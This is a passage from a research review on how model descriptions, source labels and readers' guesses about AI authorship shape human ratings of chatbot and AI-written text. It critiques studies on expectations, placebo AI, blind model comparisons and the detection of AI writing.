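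The claim that the gap did not close is harder to check. The paper reports how much each group's impressions changed, but not each group's average rating after use, and it does not test whether a gap remained. A simple model shows why the changes alone can't settle the question. Let $h$ be the tier described on the page and $s$ the true tier. Suppose that each step up in the description adds $c_0$ to the rating before use and $c_1$ to the rating after use, and that each step up in the true tier adds $b$ after use. Then

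$$\text{before} = a_0 + c_0 h, \qquad \text{after} = a_1 + c_1 h + b s$$

$$\text{change} = (a_1 - a_0) + b s - (c_0 - c_1) h$$

The researchers' analysis of changes estimates $c_0 - c_1$, the part of the description's effect that wore off, but their claim is about $c_1$, the part that remained. Even if the description had stopped mattering entirely, making $c_1$ zero, the changes would follow the same pattern, with the largest drops among the most oversold people.

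Group averages after use also wouldn't show whether the descriptions still affected ratings, because the groups differed in the quality of their chatbots as well as in what they had read. Two thirds of the oversold group used a bottom-tier model, and two thirds of the undersold group used a top-tier one. Comparing people who used the same tier avoids this problem. For example, 54 people used a top-tier model, and 18 of them read each of the three descriptions. If those who had read about GPT-5 still rated GPT-5 higher than those who had read about GPT-3.5 did, the description would still have been affecting ratings after use.

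### What people produced and how they worked

GPT-5 scored the quality of every finished picture, message and set of acronyms from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. Each step up in the model's true tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = .0006). Each step in the model's description, from undersold to matched to oversold, raised the score by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = .276).

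The estimate for the description is imprecise, though. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.38, which is consistent with no effect and also with one more than half the size of the true tier's. The design contributes to the imprecision because people whose model was oversold tended to have weaker models, so the analysis has to separate the overlapping effects of description and true tier. The true tier also had a significant effect only on the job message (p = .016) and the acronyms (p = .001). The same image generator, DALL-E 3, drew every picture, and the chatbot only refined the request.

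The groups also used the chatbot differently, mainly on the acronym task. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, while undersold participants sent fewer, longer ones that built more often on the chatbot's previous reply. The oversold group's final acronyms were also closer to the chatbot's own wording. Their average similarity was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the undersold group and 0.15 for the matched group. This may mean that people who expect a strong model hand over more of the work.

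Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description, but they compare average results across groups that used different chatbots. Someone working with GPT-3.5 might send "try again" several times regardless of what the landing page said. Comparing people who used the same tier of chatbot but read different descriptions would show how much of the difference comes from the description.

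### Why impressions followed expectations

Morabito and colleagues then asked which participants had changed their minds about the model. They tested three predictors: the scores for the finished work, the change in participants' confidence that they could do the tasks with the chatbot, and participants' reports of whether the chatbot had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The table gives the change in impression, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor.

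| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the finished work | −0.01 (p = .938) | 0.11 (p = .180) |
| Change in confidence | 0.47 (p < .001) | 0.36 (p < .001) |
| Expectations met | 0.47 (p < .001) | 0.50 (p < .001) |

One reason for this pattern is that users judge a model against what they expected. If two people get equally funny acronyms from the same model, the one who expected GPT-3.5 will be pleased and the one who expected GPT-5 will be disappointed. Users also can't see quality directly, because a funny acronym has no answer key and participants never saw what another model would have written. They did know whether the session had gone smoothly and whether they felt capable, but feeling capable was a poor guide to their results, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the change in confidence and the score.

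The strong results for expectations are weaker evidence than they look, because a participant who says that a model exceeded expectations has almost said that their impression of it improved. The researchers reply that they asked about expectations and impressions at different times and on different scales, but the questions still overlap in meaning. Confidence is a more distinct measure, but it is still a self-report from the same person in the same session, so a good mood could raise every answer.

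The lack of a link between scores and impressions is more informative. The researchers assigned descriptions independently of true tiers, so the expectations the page set were unrelated to how good each person's chatbot was. If ratings after use had tracked the quality of the work, people with better work should have raised their opinions more, but people whose work GPT-5 scored higher did not.

Those scores were a rough measure. Three members of the research team's lab, unaware of the model and the description, rated 54 entries for each task. The correlation between any two of them averaged 0.298, and the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the average of the three was 0.301. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But an average of three raters is a steadier target than a single rater. If any two raters correlate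 at $r$, a fourth rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of the three at about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}}$$

For $r = 0.298$ this is 0.41, so GPT-5 did somewhat worse than another person would have. The gap varied by task:

| Task | Expected of a fourth human rater | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job message | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Acronyms | 0.32 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 judged the pictures well, but they hardly differed between models. It was a weak judge of the two writing tasks, where the differences between tiers appeared. Noise in its scores would hide a modest link between good work and improved impressions, and could also hide a small effect of the description on quality. GPT-5 was also scoring text it had helped to write, and may have given its own style higher scores. Adjusting for the company left the results unchanged, but this would not remove a preference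 for GPT-5's writing over GPT-4's.

#### Other limits, and the claim about leaderboards

The acronym task was both the last and the most open-ended, so the experiment can't show whether descriptions matter more for open-ended work or whether their effect builds up over a session. The experiment lasted one session, whereas a person who uses a model for months has far more evidence to weigh against the claims on a launch page. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They relied instead on finding each main result on both questionnaires, but the same people filled in both, so this is weaker support than a second experiment would be.

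The paper's broadest claim is that preference data, including the data behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". The experiment doesn't establish this. To do so, it would need to compare how much the description and the true model each affect ratings after use, and the paper reports neither effect.

The setting is also different on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users see replies from two unnamed models and vote before the names appear. They see no landing page before voting, and a general belief that AI is clever should raise their opinion of both replies equally, leaving the choice between them unchanged. Expectations could still affect a vote if a user recognised a model from its style. Morabito and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

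These results apply more directly to ratings people give a named model, such as an in-app thumbs-up, a satisfaction survey, or a user's report that the new version is better than the old one. Leaderboards may also create expectations that affect those ratings, since the scores on the experiment's landing page came from one.

### Sham AI systems

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already testing descriptions of AI systems by using systems that did nothing. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where a placebo, a sham treatment such as a sugar pill, can make patients feel better because they expect it to work.

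In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words. In the first experiment, they told one group that it would get no help. They told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would read stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty. All three groups got the same 20 puzzles in random order, and the difficulty did not adapt to anyone. The researchers analysed 255 of the 369 participants and excluded the rest, mostly for failing questions about the instructions.

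The story about mistakes raised people's expectations of their own performance (p = .001) and their ratings of it afterwards (p = .022). The webcam story had no significant effect on either. Participants solved 70.6% of the puzzles with no promised help, 71.1% with the story about mistakes and 67.6% with the webcam story, and these differences were not significant.

In the second experiment, each of the 75 people analysed attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the sham AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 each time (61.2% and 60.8%), so their forecast was about right for the sham AI and too low without it. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the sham AI higher (p < .001).

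This is direct evidence that a description can affect ratings after use. A weakness is that each participant did the task under both conditions and could easily see which was supposed to be better. People who expected more from the AI also tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues regard this as partial support for an effect on performance, but they assigned descriptions rather than expectations, so something else could have produced the correlation.

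A favourable description can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Michalco and colleagues, who showed people good, neutral or bad reviews of a game before they played it. Good reviews raised players' ratings of a game that lived up to them, but lowered ratings of an unenjoyable one. An oversold chatbot could therefore get lower ratings than an honestly described one if the shortfall is obvious enough. This is another reason to want Morabito and colleagues' ratings after use.

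#### Why negative descriptions did not make expectations negative

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to produce the opposite of a placebo effect. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that an AI that adjusted the task's pace had improved people's performance and reduced their stress. The others read that the AI was unreliable, had worsened performance and had increased stress. Everyone did 200 trials with the sham AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive".

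Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Averaged over estimates made before and after the task, the 64 participants put their scores at 142 of 200 letters correct with the AI and 130 without it. The difference between the two descriptions was too small to detect.

Performance also improved slightly, which Kosch and colleagues had not found. With the AI supposedly active, participants responded 7 milliseconds faster and got 90.1% of the letters right, compared with 89.4% without it. A difference this small would rarely matter in practice, but it suggests that beliefs about an AI can sometimes change what people do as well as how they rate themselves.

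One possible explanation is that participants had not taken in the negative description. Kloft and colleagues tested this online with 90 people, all of whom read the description. Forty-six had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and the other 44 could continue whatever they answered. The table gives their expectations of working with the AI.

| Expectation | No correct answers required | Correct answers required | Neutral answer |
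|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance with AI (1–7) | 5.11 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Speed with AI (0–100) | 70.1 | 60.7 | 50 |
| Extra correct answers with AI | 20.2 | 2.7 | 0 |

Inattention explains part of the result. People who had to understand the text had lower expectations, and their forecasts of correct answers showed no clear advantage for the AI. But even they expected to perform better and faster overall with the system, although they had just confirmed that it made people perform worse.

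Participants' written explanations suggest why. Of 180 statements, 64 described AI as a helpful assistant, 27 expressed general trust in AI, 44 expressed uncertainty, and only 13 predicted that it would hinder them. Kloft and colleagues argue that people bring beliefs about AI from everyday life, and that an assistant that worsens performance doesn't fit their idea of an assistant.

In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the undersold group did lower their opinion of the model's intelligence. The description they read was more believable. It presented the chatbot as an older model with lower scores than its successors, which many people already knew to be true of GPT-3.5, and did not claim that it would do harm. Even so, the group's average of 4.79 was above the midpoint of the 7-point scale. Descriptions seem able to raise or lower expectations within a generally favourable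 view of AI, but neither experiment turned that view negative.

### Stated accuracy and stated motives

The scores on a landing page loosely indicate how often a model is right. Earlier experiments told people a model's accuracy directly. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told participants how accurate a predictive model had been on test data, then let them see how it performed. The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often they changed their own predictions to match the model's. The second measure captures reliance, which matters more than a rating if the model is wrong.

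Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the influence of the stated figure could change with what people saw. This fits the idea that people start with a description and revise their view with experience. When a model predicts something checkable, users can learn from feedback that the advertised figure was wrong, unlike in the chatbot experiment, since someone writing a job application with a chatbot gets no such feedback.

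*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared how a model's accuracy and its expressed confidence in its predictions affect people's willingness to follow it. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence, especially once people had watched the model perform. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

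A description can also be about a chatbot's supposed motives instead of its ability. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring, manipulative or no motives. Those who perceived a caring motive found it more trustworthy and empathetic and thought it performed better.

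This finding comes from grouping people by what they came to believe as well as what they read. People who enjoyed the conversation may have been more willing to believe that the AI cared, so part of the association could come from the experience shaping the belief. Still, the finding suggests that a description can affect ratings of performance without mentioning performance.

### The blind vote on GPT-5 and GPT-4o

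When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and less creative. The company brought GPT-4o back as an option within about a day. These users knew which model they were using, and some had grown attached to the old one, so their opinions reflected both the text and the model's name.

An anonymous developer then built a website that showed two replies to the same prompt without naming the models, and asked visitors to choose one in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, and a substantial minority preferred GPT-4o. These votes provide little support for the idea that the outcry was about the name.

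The results come from people who chose to take the test and publish their outcome. A GPT-4o enthusiast who turned out to prefer GPT-5 had more reason to post than someone who got the expected result, though some people may have kept an embarrassing result to themselves. VentureBeat gives no vote totals, so readers can't tell how many visitors finished the test or how close the split was.

A short test is also weak evidence of any one person's preference. Someone with no preference has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same model in at least four of five rounds, and the website's results would then seem to show a favourite. Over 20 rounds, they would have only about a 4% chance of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5.

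The developer also told both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise users could have told them apart too easily. This improved the blinding but removed some of the differences that users had complained about. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth missed it over long conversations, while the test compared single short replies. The test also used a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, so it could not measure everything that had changed in the product.

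Most importantly, nobody voted on the same pairs with the names showing. Testing the name's effect would require randomly assigning visitors to see no names, true names or swapped names, as in the human-and-AI experiments, and recording every vote. Without those groups, the website could show at most which short replies its visitors liked, not how much the name "GPT-5" changed their opinion.

### Descriptions other than capability

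Developers also call their models "aligned", "safer" or "newly trained". The closest evidence on the effect of such labels concerns notices that a model has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites Pareek and colleagues' finding that telling users about an update can help restore trust after a system has failed, and Zhang and colleagues' finding that users often keep trusting a system even when an update makes it worse. Both findings are about trust in a system over time, not ratings of a fixed text.

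None of the experiments described here labelled an output as coming from an "aligned" or "safer" model. Their evidence on models described as better or worse concerns capability, and it may not carry over to these labels. A reader who sees "safer" might trust an answer more, or might expect it to be evasive and rate it as less useful. An experiment could test this by putting the word above half the copies of the same answers and asking raters about trust and usefulness separately.

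## When raters guess the source themselves

Raters still form beliefs about a text's source when it is hidden. In the experiment on persuasive policy messages, most participants who saw no label had an opinion about whether a person or an AI had written their message. Such guesses can be associated with a change in the rating whether or not they are right, so an unlabelled rating still depends partly on what the rater believes about the source.

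### Ten poems and their guessed authors

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Beauty Is Human*, 2026) measured how closely guesses and ratings were related by reanalysing a poetry experiment that Porter and Machery published in 2024. Participants read ten poems, five by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the styles of other poets. They rated each poem from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities, such as how good, beautiful or moving it was. One group was told that a named poet had written each poem, and another that an AI program had. The remaining 230 people were told nothing about the author and, after rating each poem, said whether they thought a human or an AI program had written it.

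These 230 people guessed correctly for 47.3% of the poems, slightly worse than tossing a coin. They mistook ChatGPT's poems for human work more often than they correctly identified the real poets' poems as human, and they also thought ChatGPT's poems were better.

| | ChatGPT's poems | Human poets' poems |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of how good the poem was (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.18 |
| Share of guesses that said "human" | 61% | 55% |
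| Rise in the chance of a "human" guess per extra rating point | 11.7 points | 11.4 points |

The last row needs some explanation. Some people call most poems human, and some poems look both good and human to everyone, so a simple correlation between ratings and guesses would mix several things together. Chen and colleagues removed these differences with the model

$$G_{ij} = \beta R_{ij} + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

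Here $G_{ij}$ is 1 if participant $i$ guessed that a human wrote poem $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $R_{ij}$ is the participant's rating of how good the poem was. The term $\alpha_i$ is the participant's general tendency to guess "human", $\gamma_j$ is how human the poem looks to participants in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error term. Across all ten poems, $\beta$ was 0.115, so each extra point that a participant gave a poem went with a chance of guessing "human" that was 11.5 percentage points higher, after accounting for $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_j$.

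The increase was almost the same for both kinds of poem, so high ratings went with wrong guesses ("human" for a ChatGPT poem) about as strongly as with right ones. One comparison did differ by source. Participants were 32.7 points more likely to say "human" about their top-rated poem when a poet had written it, and 18.5 points more likely when ChatGPT had.

Chen and colleagues also reversed the model to predict ratings from guesses. Controlling for the poem and the participant, ratings were 0.89 points higher when participants guessed that a poem was human than when they guessed it was AI. In the groups that saw labels, naming a poet instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points. The two gaps differ by only 0.08 points (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.31).

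The two gaps measure different things, so their sizes don't show whether a guess affects a rating as much as a label does. The label gap is between groups of people who were told different things, while the guess gap is between poems that each person sorted for themselves. The human label also named a famous poet, so part of its effect may come from reputation, and a guess is usually less certain than a statement from the experimenter. For both reasons, the guess gap would probably be smaller if belief about the author were the only influence. Its size suggests that something else may contribute to it.

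The 11.5 points and the 0.89 points are also a single finding seen from two sides. In models of this kind, the two slopes multiply to give the squared correlation between guess and rating, after removing differences between participants and between poems:

$$r^2 = 0.115 \times 0.89 \approx 0.10, \qquad r \approx 0.32$$

The correlation is moderate, and it would be the same whether guesses changed ratings or ratings changed guesses.

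#### How far guesses can distort a blind comparison

Suppose that believing in a human author really does add $\delta$ points to a rating. If readers guess "human" for a share $p_{\text{AI}}$ of the AI texts and a share $p_{\text{H}}$ of the human texts, then guessing adds

$$\delta\,(p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{H}})$$

to the AI texts' lead. For the poems, even if the guess caused the entire 0.89-point gap, this comes to 0.89 × (0.61 − 0.55), or about 0.05 points out of a lead of 1.12. The guesses hardly affected the comparison because they were almost unrelated to who had actually written the poems. If readers had instead called 80% of the human poems and 30% of ChatGPT's poems human, the same gap would have cost ChatGPT about 0.45 points. So guessing does the most damage to a blind comparison when raters are good at it.

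### The guess, the rating, or something behind both

Readers who suspect that a machine wrote a poem may enjoy it less. Conversely, readers who are moved by a poem may take that as evidence that a person wrote it, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference. Some other response, such as sensing an intention behind the lines, could also raise both the rating and the chance of guessing "human". Finally, some readers may want their answers to be consistent, so after praising a poem they say that a human wrote it.

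Chen and colleagues also analysed a second dataset, a public online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures and then named a favourite. The 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The difference was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognising famous paintings does not explain it.

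If suspecting AI spoils enjoyment, the association between liking a picture and guessing its source should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points for those with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 points for those with the highest. The association that remains among people who admire AI art fits the opposite explanation, that liking a picture affects the guess, because these people have less reason to mark a picture down for being AI. Both interpretations are uncertain because people gave their opinion of AI art after the test, and someone who admires AI art may still value human work more.

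Some readers say they guessed the author from the quality of the writing. In another experiment, Porter and Machery collected 5,238 written explanations for guesses about whether a human or an AI wrote a poem. Words such as "beautiful" or "soul" appeared in 8.5% of the explanations, and 90% of those accompanied a guess of "human". Words such as "generic" or "soulless" appeared in 4.4%, and only 7% of those accompanied a guess of "human". The keyword count is crude. It classified one participant's explanation that a poem was too touching for an emotionless AI as a complaint about the poem's lack of merit.

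#### Designs that separate the explanations

Assigning source labels at random isolates the effect of belief on ratings, and the labelled groups in the poetry experiment show that this effect exists. They don't show how strong it is when readers are only tentatively guessing the source themselves, and they can't show whether liking a poem changes the guess.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which 65 people sorted 60 images into computer-generated and human-made, either before or after rating them. People gave lower ratings to the images they sorted as computer-generated whichever task came first, so the order of the tasks does not explain the association. But people may form a belief about the source before anyone asks them about it. In the poetry experiment, the consent page said that the study was about perceptions of authorship, and after the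 first poem everyone knew that the question about the author was coming. They could have been guessing while they read, before they gave a rating.

Neither design changes how much people like a text. Chen and colleagues suggest doing this with a method from research on mood. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, but this effect shrinks if someone points out what caused the mood. Similarly, if readers take their enjoyment of a poem as evidence that a human wrote it, pointing out another cause of that enjoyment should weaken the link between rating and guess. If the guess drives the enjoyment instead, the reminder should change little. But the reminder might itself change how people read or what they suspect, so the experiment would need a comparison group with a different reminder.

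### The cues readers use

Researchers can also change a feature that readers associate with AI writing and see whether ratings change, but they first need to know which features those are. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to guess the source of self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Real users had written some of them, and language models of the time had generated the others. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50–52% of the time. Accuracy stayed in that range with payment for correct answers (51.6%) and with feedback after each guess (51.2%).

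Participants agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, which suggests they relied on some of the same cues. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that were associated with a guess of "AI" with those that were actually more common in AI texts.

| Feature of the text | Readers tended to guess | Actually more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | AI | AI texts |
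| Repetition | AI | AI texts |
| Grammatical problems | AI | Human texts |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human texts |
| First-person speech and family topics | Human | Neither |
| Greater length and a focus on past events | Human | Neither |

Readers gave too little weight to cues that could have helped them identify AI-written text. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group of 1,300 workers whether each text was nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote it. A rule that marked a text as AI-written if at least one in three workers noticed either problem was right 58.8% of the time. That is still poor, but better than the 51.7% accuracy of participants asked directly about the source.

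In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers on the earlier guesses and used them to pick AI texts that people would probably take for human. Readers called these texts human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts written by people. Readers' guesses are therefore predictable enough to exploit. If readers also rate text lower when they think it is AI-written, people who make grammatical mistakes or use long words could get lower ratings for their own writing.

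These experiments measured guesses, not ratings, so they can't show whether changing a guess changes a rating. Collecting ratings too would not fully solve the problem, because a cue can affect a rating directly. For example, mentioning family may make a profile seem warmer as well as more human.

A similar problem appears in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), in which two AI models each rewrote six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 using four different prompts. Readers identified 38.7% of the posts as AI-altered when the prompt only asked the model to refine the post. When the prompt also asked for one new idea, they identified 48.6%, yet they found those posts more trustworthy than the ones that were only refined (p = .006). But the added request had changed the posts' content as well as their style. A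 clean test needs a cue that changes raters' guesses about the source and nothing else they care about. Such a cue may be hard to find, because style is part of what makes writing good or bad.

### Readers who spotted the model and still preferred it

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, found a case where readers who suspected AI did not prefer something else, contrary to what the poem results might suggest. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. Each person rated and ranked four replies to each of two requests, shown in random order with the sources hidden: the forum's top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. At the end, they saw all eight replies again and marked any they thought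 an AI had generated.

The raters marked about one in five human comments as AI, and they marked the models' replies as AI far more often. They still ranked both models' replies above the human comments. They marked GPT-4o's replies as AI more often than GPT-5's (p < .05), yet rated GPT-4o slightly better on almost every quality.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that being easy to detect did not reduce preference for the models' advice, but their data show only that people still preferred the advice when it was recognisable as AI. The preference might have been stronger if nobody had suspected the replies came from AI. Guesses followed the actual source here, unlike in the poetry experiment, so a penalty for suspected AI could have reduced the models' lead considerably. The researchers could check this by comparing the ratings that the same GPT-4o reply got from people who marked it as AI and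 from people who didn't.

Raters heard about AI authorship only after they had finished rating. This avoided planting suspicion during the ratings, but many raters may have identified the models' replies only once they were asked to look for them, so the marks don't show what raters believed when they ranked the replies.

The type of text may also explain part of the difference from the poems. Readers of poetry often treat beauty as a sign of a human author. In advice, the qualities people like, such as clarity and thoroughness, may also make a reply look like AI, so raters would tend to prefer the replies they suspect are AI-written.

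In a follow-up experiment with 49 raters, Kumar and colleagues used a model to edit either top-voted human comments or GPT-4o's replies, with or without guidance based on the earlier raters' suggestions. The raters were least likely to mark the guided edits of human comments as AI, but they ranked those edits last. So readers may believe a person wrote a text and still not like it better.

### The replicant effect

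Raters' beliefs about the whole set of texts can matter as much as their beliefs about a single text. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, ran three experiments on trust in Airbnb hosts. People had written every profile, but the researchers led participants to believe that AI had written some or all of them. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed were AI-written when they thought the set contained both human and AI profiles, but not when they thought AI had written all of them. The paper named this pattern the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

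One plausible reason is that readers learn little about a host from AI use if every host uses it. In a mixed set, AI use seems to separate hosts who made an effort from those who did not. A mixed set also gives readers a reason to look for signs of AI. Either effect could contribute to the larger penalties that the meta-analysis found in within-subjects studies.

Joos and colleagues had 214 participants each rate one original LinkedIn post and three AI-altered ones, and did not mention AI or ask about authorship until all the ratings were done. Altered posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a 5-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125). Participants then judged the authorship of 49.1% of the posts correctly and 37.7% incorrectly, and answered "don't know" for the rest. They tended to assume a human author, so they were right about 67.3% of the original posts but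 only 43.0% of the altered ones.

Joos and colleagues argue that their participants had little reason to ask who had written the posts, so the replicant effect did not arise. Their follow-up questions cast some doubt on this, because 64% of participants said that whether a post sounded like AI had influenced their ratings. They may have said so only because the researchers had just asked them about AI. Or people may now assume that any collection of posts is mixed, so that leaving AI out of the instructions no longer prevents suspicion. Participants who reported relying on this cue rated the altered posts lower than the originals (r = −0.18 for trustworthiness). Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so, as with the poems, this correlation doesn't show whether suspicion lowered the ratings or a low opinion of the posts led to suspicion.

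#### Suspicion among expert readers and book buyers

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a machine-learning background three kinds of research abstract: the human-written original, a version edited by the model Llama 3.1 8B, and a version that the model wrote from the full paper. They told about half of the readers which kind they were reading and asked the others to guess. The guessers were right in 35 of 98 cases, close to the one in three expected by chance. In only ten cases did they guess that a model had written the whole abstract.

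Akpinar and colleagues report that these readers favoured abstracts they believed were written by humans. On scales from −2 to 2, abstracts that readers took for human-written scored 0.51 for engagement and 0.78 for conciseness, while those they took for fully AI-generated scored 0.43 and 0.56. For clarity, the abstracts taken for AI-generated scored slightly higher (0.59 against 0.53). This is weak evidence that the guess affected the ratings, because the researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether the averages differed from each other, and the AI averages come from those ten cases. The researchers also acknowledge that readers may have guessed the author from the abstract's quality.

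Akpinar and colleagues also compared readers who guessed the source with readers who were told it. Average trust in the original abstracts was 0.38 among guessers and 0.78 among informed readers. For edited abstracts it was 0.28 and 0.83, but for fully AI-generated ones it was nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.54. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that uncertain readers become "authenticity detectives" who search for signs of AI instead of judging the content, and that disclosure removes the need to search. The figures also fit a form of the replicant effect, since the fully AI-generated abstracts were the most trusted among guessers and the least trusted among informed readers. With so few readers and no reported test of these differences, both interpretations are tentative.

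Online bookshops sell both human-written and AI-generated books, and buyers usually can't check which is which. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews suggested that an AI had written the book. For books about generative AI the share was 35.1% (13 of 37), though all 13 reviews concerned just three titles. Reading about chatbots may prompt buyers to suspect AI authorship, or AI may really have written more of these books. Self-published books drew more suspicion than books from established publishers, which fits the second explanation. Some reviewers may also be good at recognising AI writing. Dibia cites earlier research in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy.

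In at least two cases, the suspicion was certainly wrong. One reviewer suggested in 2024 that AI had generated much of a book, and another in 2025 compared a book to text copied from ChatGPT. The books dated from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. These reviewers seem to have disliked the books first and then used "AI" as a name for writing they found generic. Other reviews fit this pattern. Those suspecting AI complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviews did, and 7 of the 36 clear accusations gave no evidence. But Dibia looked for suspicion only in reviews with low ratings, so the data don't show how often readers suspected AI and liked the book anyway.

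## Labels and telling right answers from wrong ones

A label on a poem or a short story can only make readers like it more or less, because there is no correct answer. Many model outputs make claims that are right or wrong, so a label on them can also affect whether raters notice errors, which an average rating alone can't show.

### Discrimination and criterion

Psychologists who study yes-or-no judgments use signal detection theory to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how readily they say "correct". Let the hit rate $H$ be the share of right answers that raters judge correct, and let the false-positive rate $F$ be the share of wrong answers that they judge correct.

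The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression of being correct. The impressions from right answers and from wrong answers form two bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the rater says "correct" whenever an impression is stronger than some cut-off. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the centres:

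$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ is the one used earlier for choices between two texts. A $d'$ of zero means the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A positive $c$ means the rater is strict, and a negative $c$ means the rater is lenient.

A rater who accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37 and a $c$ of −0.16. The table compares this rater (A) with three others, assuming that half of the answers are right.

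| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 55% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| B | 70% | 20% | 45% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| C | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| D | 80% | 10% | 45% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Rater B is as good as A at telling right from wrong but is stricter, so B accepts fewer answers of both kinds. Rater C accepts as many right answers as A but more wrong ones. Raters B and D accept the same share of answers overall, but D is far better at telling right from wrong. If an AI label cut the share of answers that people accept from 55% to 45%, they could have become stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong, like B, or they could have become better at it, like D.

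In the UK experiment on news articles, everyone read the same article, so the drop in perceived accuracy can't show whether the note about ChatGPT would have helped readers spot an inaccurate one. Testing that requires putting the same labels on both accurate and inaccurate texts.

Most such experiments use a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Discrimination then corresponds to the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong texts, and dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the ratings gives an estimate of $d'$. A label that raises or lowers both averages by the same amount has moved only the criterion.

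### Fallacious comments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, 505 American online workers judged the reasoning in comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One example was the argument that because fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Fallacies suit this kind of experiment because raters can find the error in the text without outside knowledge.

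After reading a short introduction to fallacies, participants rated 32 comments from 1 to 5 for logical accuracy and rated their confidence in each judgment on a similar scale. Some participants saw an article with a sound comment and others saw it with a fallacious one, so the articles' topics can't explain differences in ratings between the two kinds of comment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. Four groups each saw a different label saying who had written all the comments, and the fifth saw no label. People had written every comment with AI assistance, so only one of the four labels was true.

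| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
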